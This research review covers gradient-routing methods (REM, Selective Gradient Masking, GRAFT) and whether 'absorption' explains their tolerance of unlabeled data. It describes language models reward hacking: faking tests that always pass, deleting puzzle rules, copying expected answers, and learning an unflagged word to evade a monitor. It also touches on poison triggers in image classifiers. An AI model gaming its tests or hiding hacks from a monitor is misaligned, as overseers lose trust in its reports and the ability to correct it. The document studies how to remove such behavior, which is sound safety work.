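REM adds new neurons to the trained network, then makes the original part unlearn the known corrupted images. Unlearning damages the original part's general accuracy, so REM finetunes the whole network on all the training data, including the undiscovered corrupted images. Each image passes through the original network and a random subset of the new neurons. The known corrupted images all share one subset, which is meant to capture the corruption. Finally, REM deletes the new neurons.

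The team tested three kinds of corruption, with between 10 and 100 percent of the corrupted images discovered. They scored each method by multiplying its accuracy on clean test images by its accuracy on corrupted ones, measured against the correct labels. On a standard set of small photographs, REM averaged 73 percent, while retraining from scratch without the known corrupted images (equivalent to data filtering) averaged 49 percent. Redirection accounted for little of this gap, since a version that kept the unlearning but replaced redirection with ordinary finetuning averaged 70 percent.

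Schoepf and colleagues also found that some missed examples do much more harm than others. A random wrong label mostly affects the image that carries it. A poison trigger is a visual pattern that makes the classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. Every poisoned image trains the classifier to respond to the same trigger, so retraining can fail even if only a few of these images remain. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar problem, and that general concepts are harder to keep out than memorized passages.

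## Is absorption the reason missing labels are tolerated?

The removal experiments measure how much of a capability survives ablation, but they don't show why the retained parameters learned so little from the unlabeled data. Absorption is the usual explanation. Shilov and colleagues made the most direct attempt to observe it, by measuring which parameters would change from training on an unlabeled Spanish story.

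### Where the updates go

They took a model trained with Selective Gradient Masking on the English and Spanish stories, gave it new stories in both languages with all masks off, and computed the gradient for each story. For the routed and the retained parameters separately, they then calculated a relative gradient norm:

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The numerator is the overall size of the gradient for a group of parameters $\theta$, and the denominator is the overall size of the parameters. Dividing by parameter size lets us compare a small group with a large one.

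Spanish stories gave the routed parameters larger relative gradients than the retained ones, and English stories did the reverse. The routed parameters also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English, while the retained parameters responded only slightly more strongly to English. Shilov and colleagues conclude that absorption "indeed emerges in practice".

The model in this test had trained with perfect labels, so apart from the word embeddings, its retained parameters had never learned from a Spanish story. The result shows which part would learn more from an unlabeled story once the two parts have specialized. When a fifth of the Spanish is unlabeled from the start, both parts begin learning it at the same time, and this test can't show whether the routed part would still learn more.

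The retained parameters can also do most of the learning from Spanish text even when the routed parameters have a larger relative gradient norm. In this model, retained parameters outnumber routed ones by about 31 to 1 within each layer. If individual weights are of similar size in both groups, the retained group's overall norm is about 5.6 times larger (the square root of 31). If its relative gradient norm on Spanish were half that of the routed group, its actual gradient norm would be 2.8 times larger. Under plain gradient descent, a group's contribution to reducing the loss grows with the square of its gradient norm, so the retained group would contribute almost eight times as much.

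Shilov and colleagues were puzzled by the weak separation in the retained parameters, because the removal results suggested that Spanish would update those parameters very little. They suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. For example, training on a Spanish story might change the retained parameters so that they make better use of features in the routed part, and that change would be of no use after the routed part is ablated.

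### A monitor with a blind spot

The Spanish labels were missing at random, which is the easy case for absorption. If a classifier consistently misses one type of example, the routed parameters get a head start only on the features that type shares with the detected examples. Neither the routed parameters nor the rest of the network has a head start on the type's other features, so ablation may leave many of them in place.

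Ward and colleagues tested systematic gaps in labels in reinforcement learning, where they are especially troublesome because a model can learn to exploit them. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the developer didn't intend, such as by rewriting the test meant to check its answer. Developers can use an automated monitor to flag and penalize hacks, but this also gives the model an incentive to find hacks that the monitor misses.

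The method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), adds two equal sets of new neurons, called the routed and retained adapters, to every layer of a pretrained model and freezes everything else. The model attempts each task with both adapters switched on. Attempts that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the routed one, at double strength. The doubling keeps the overall training pressure toward flagged hacks the same as it would be without routing. If that pressure dropped, the monitor would act as a hidden penalty, and training would again favor avoiding detection.

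After training, the developer deletes the routed adapter. To keep the remaining model competent, GRAFT also trains the retained adapter on its own for part of the time, usually on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to hack. Ward and colleagues call these training steps anchor updates.

### Three possible mechanisms

Flagged hacks never update the retained adapter, so whatever it learns about hacking from the main tasks comes from undetected hacks. The amount depends roughly on three things multiplied together:

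$$\text{undetected hacks sampled}\times\text{size of each update}\times\text{share reaching the retained adapter}$$

Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms, each of which could reduce a different factor. In preempting exploration, a model that already earns full reward from detected hacks has less to gain from undetected ones, so it may rarely try them. Inoculation reduces the size of each update because the model has less left to learn from undetected hacks if the routed adapter has already made them likely. Absorption, in their narrow sense, reduces the share of each update that reaches the retained adapter, because the update strengthens existing features in the routed adapter instead of building new ones elsewhere.

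By these definitions, the three-step hypothesis of Cloud and colleagues mostly describes inoculation. Only their added remark that absorption may amplify the features that cause it describes the narrow version of absorption. An experiment can therefore support their hypothesis without showing that the routed parameters take a growing share of each update.

### The 8-billion-parameter experiment

The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returns its solution and the test that checks it, and it earns full reward if the solution passes. It can cheat by substituting a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every fake test but neither of the other two cheats.

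When the team penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped faking tests and instead deleted the rule about numbers in about 26 percent of attempts. Under GRAFT, it faked tests in up to 38 percent of attempts before ablation. After ablation, it cheated in 1.6 percent of attempts, compared with 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning. It also solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model when tested on a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible.

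As a control, the team trained both adapters on everything, ignored the monitor and still deleted one adapter at the end. That model hacked in about 22 percent of attempts, so routing mattered. But the types of hack the monitor could not detect never emerged during GRAFT training, which left almost nothing for the routed adapter to absorb. Preempted exploration is enough to explain GRAFT's low hack rate.

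A follow-up test better supports the first step of the original hypothesis, that narrow labels create features with a broader use. Ward and colleagues gave the trained model ordinary programming problems in a similar format. With both adapters on, it hacked in 40 percent of attempts, compared with 12 percent for the base model. It mostly did so by copying the expected answers from the visible tests into its code, which had not been possible in the puzzles. Deleting the routed adapter brought the rate down to 10 percent, so that adapter had evidently learned something more general than faking tests. But in four of five further variants that looked less like the training format, the full model hacked about as rarely as the base model.

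Another result weakens the case that absorption is necessary. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to cheat during training and removes it afterwards, worked as well as GRAFT when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating. This technique has no separate parameters that could absorb an update.

### Undetected hacks that did occur

The team also trained a model with 135 million parameters in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions such as "What color is a banana?" It earns extra reward on color questions for using the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flags the last three but misses "indeed". When the team penalized flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

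In some of these environments, the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout GRAFT training, so those hacks repeatedly updated both adapters. Hack rates still fell to around zero after ablation, whereas the control without routing learned both detected and undetected hacks. Preempted exploration can't explain this, so the cause could be inoculation, absorption or something else.

The anchor updates in these runs may also have helped, because they used the same environments and penalized flagged hacks. They made up a fifth of the samples and trained the retained adapter directly against some kinds of hacking. This penalty is unlikely to fully explain the low hack rates, since penalties alone produced models that used many undetected hacks. Average hack rates also stayed low when the team dropped the anchor updates. But performance on the intended task then fell to near zero in two of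 the six environments, and a model that can barely do the task may also be too damaged to hack.

Ward and colleagues then combined systematic gaps with random ones by having the monitor flag only a random 50, 25 or 10 percent of the hacks it could detect. GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty method at every level, and it often reduced hacking substantially even at 10 percent. But it also often did worse on the intended task.

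### Finetuning on a fixed dataset

In the largest experiment, the team removed exploration by finetuning Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of records of AI agents working on programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacks. The team labeled a random 20 percent of the hacks, so about 44 percent of the unlabeled records still contained hacks.

They tested the model on 99 new tasks, using a prompt that urged it to look for shortcuts. After ablation, the GRAFT model never hacked. The control without routing hacked on roughly 80 percent of tasks. This difference is far too large to be an accident of which tasks were in the test, although the team trained each model only once. (The missing labels were random here, so this experiment doesn't test a blind spot.)

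Absorption alone doesn't explain the zero hacking rate. If the routed adapter had taken in everything about hacking, the ablated GRAFT model should behave like a model trained only on the honest records. But a model trained only on those records hacked on about 30 percent of tasks, as did the model before finetuning. Because the routed adapter made hacking more likely during training, the retained adapter may have learned to make it less likely in order to predict the honest records, and this effect would remain after ablation. This resembles the "tug of war" that Cloud and colleagues worried about in language models, and Ward and colleagues report no test that rules it out.

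Without the prompt urging shortcuts, routing made no clear difference. GRAFT hacked on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks, but so did most other methods, including the control without routing. That control also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT.

### Separating inoculation from absorption

One comparison in the 32-billion-parameter experiment comes close to separating the two remaining mechanisms. The team first trained an inoculation adapter on the labeled hacks, then froze it and left it switched on while training the retained adapter on the unlabeled records. The frozen adapter can still reduce the error on unlabeled hacks, but it can't absorb updates from them.

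GRAFT did better than this baseline, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that inoculation by a fixed adapter doesn't fully explain GRAFT's results. But the comparison doesn't isolate absorption, because GRAFT's routed adapter keeps learning from unlabeled hacks and so also becomes better at inoculating as training continues. The two methods also present the data in different orders, and each was again trained only once.

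A less formal result concerns the design of the adapters. Ward and colleagues also tried low-rank adapters, which add small changes to the model's existing weight matrices, and found that they localized behavior less well. Two such adapters acting on the same matrix $W$ produce

$$W+\Delta_1+\Delta_2.$$

If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ could take any values, every unmasked example would give both of them the same gradient, whatever each had already learned. This is the plain-sum version of the toy example, in which the routed part reduces the shared error but never receives more than half of an unlabeled update. Adapters with their own neurons are closer to the product version, in which the larger part receives a larger share. Inoculation can work in both designs, so we would expect worse localization with low-rank adapters if absorption in the narrow sense also contributes.

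Ward and colleagues give no figures for this comparison. Their argument also applies only partly to real low-rank adapters, which are products of two small matrices. Roland and colleagues found little difference between the two designs in a model with 100 million parameters, but their data was fully labeled, so the result didn't depend on where unlabeled updates went.

### The missing gradient separation

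Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak. In exploratory runs in the toy environments, they didn't find the strong separation in gradient norms that Shilov and colleagues reported.

This counts against absorption less than it might seem to, because a relative gradient norm can miss absorption completely. In the product version of the toy example, the routed part is $a=u^2$, the retained part is $b=w^2$, and the remaining error is $e$. The gradients for $u$ and $w$ have sizes $2ue$ and $2we$. Dividing by the size of each parameter gives

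$$\frac{2ue}{u}=\frac{2we}{w}=2e.$$

The relative norms are equal throughout training, yet most of the learning from unlabeled data goes into the routed part.

Other versions of the toy example give different results. In the plain sum, the retained part has the larger relative norm because it receives the same gradient and is smaller. If each part were a product of three equal weights, the routed part would have the larger relative norm. The measure therefore depends on how the network combines its weights, and neither a separation nor its absence settles the question. A more informative test would be to train a model from the start with some labels missing and measure how much each unlabeled update improves the retained parameters on their own.

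A small 2026 experiment by an independent researcher tried to steer absorption through initialization, without labeling or routing any attempts. The researcher initialized one adapter in a direction associated with hacking and the other in the opposite direction, then trained both on everything. Deleting the first adapter reduced the hack rate from 0.529 to 0.195. A control with the signs reversed ended at 0.22, so the choice of direction may have contributed little to the reduction.

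GRAM, a modular pretraining method, still removed much of the restricted knowledge when half the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues attribute this tolerance to absorption, but write that they don't know whether this account "holds up under direct investigation". Their half-label experiment compared complete methods, so it can't separate the possible mechanisms. A further experiment could do so by keeping GRAM's modules switched on for unlabeled text but stopping that text from updating them. Inoculation would still operate, so any increase in the restricted knowledge left after ablation would show how much the modules' continued learning contributes.

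### When absorption should fail

Absorption depends on the routed parameters learning something from labeled cases that also helps with unlabeled ones. In a toy addition environment, Ward and colleagues used a monitor that flagged answers containing "indeed" and missed those with only "actually", "exactly" or "quite". When they reversed this blind spot, they found a failure in which the ablated model hacked at a rate of about 60 percent.

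The likely problem is a shortage of detected examples, since the words are so similar in meaning. Before training, the reversed monitor could detect only about 19 percent of the model's hacks in this environment. The same swap did little harm in two other environments, where the detectable shares were about 41 and 67 percent. Ward and colleagues also point to this share. But it can't be the only factor, because GRAFT succeeded in the banana-question environment with a starting share of about 20 percent. The mix of hacks the model produces during training probably matters too.

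All of these monitors were simple rules. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, describes the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. A language model used as the monitor could have blind spots that are much harder to describe, and the hacks it misses might share fewer features with the hacks it catches.

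Absorption can also pull wanted skills into the routed part of the network. Honest attempts update both of GRAFT's adapters, so some of the skill they teach may end up in the routed adapter and be lost when it is removed. Ward and colleagues suggest this is one reason GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than penalties did. Training the retained parameters on their own reduces the problem, but it requires data that are reasonably free of the unwanted behavior. In reinforcement learning, any hacks that earn reward during this training could become more common.

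The difficulty is greatest with entangled capabilities. If a virology module absorbs general biology, ablating the module removes that knowledge too, but any biology left in the retained parameters can still help with the forbidden task. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing could plausibly make the trade-off more efficient.
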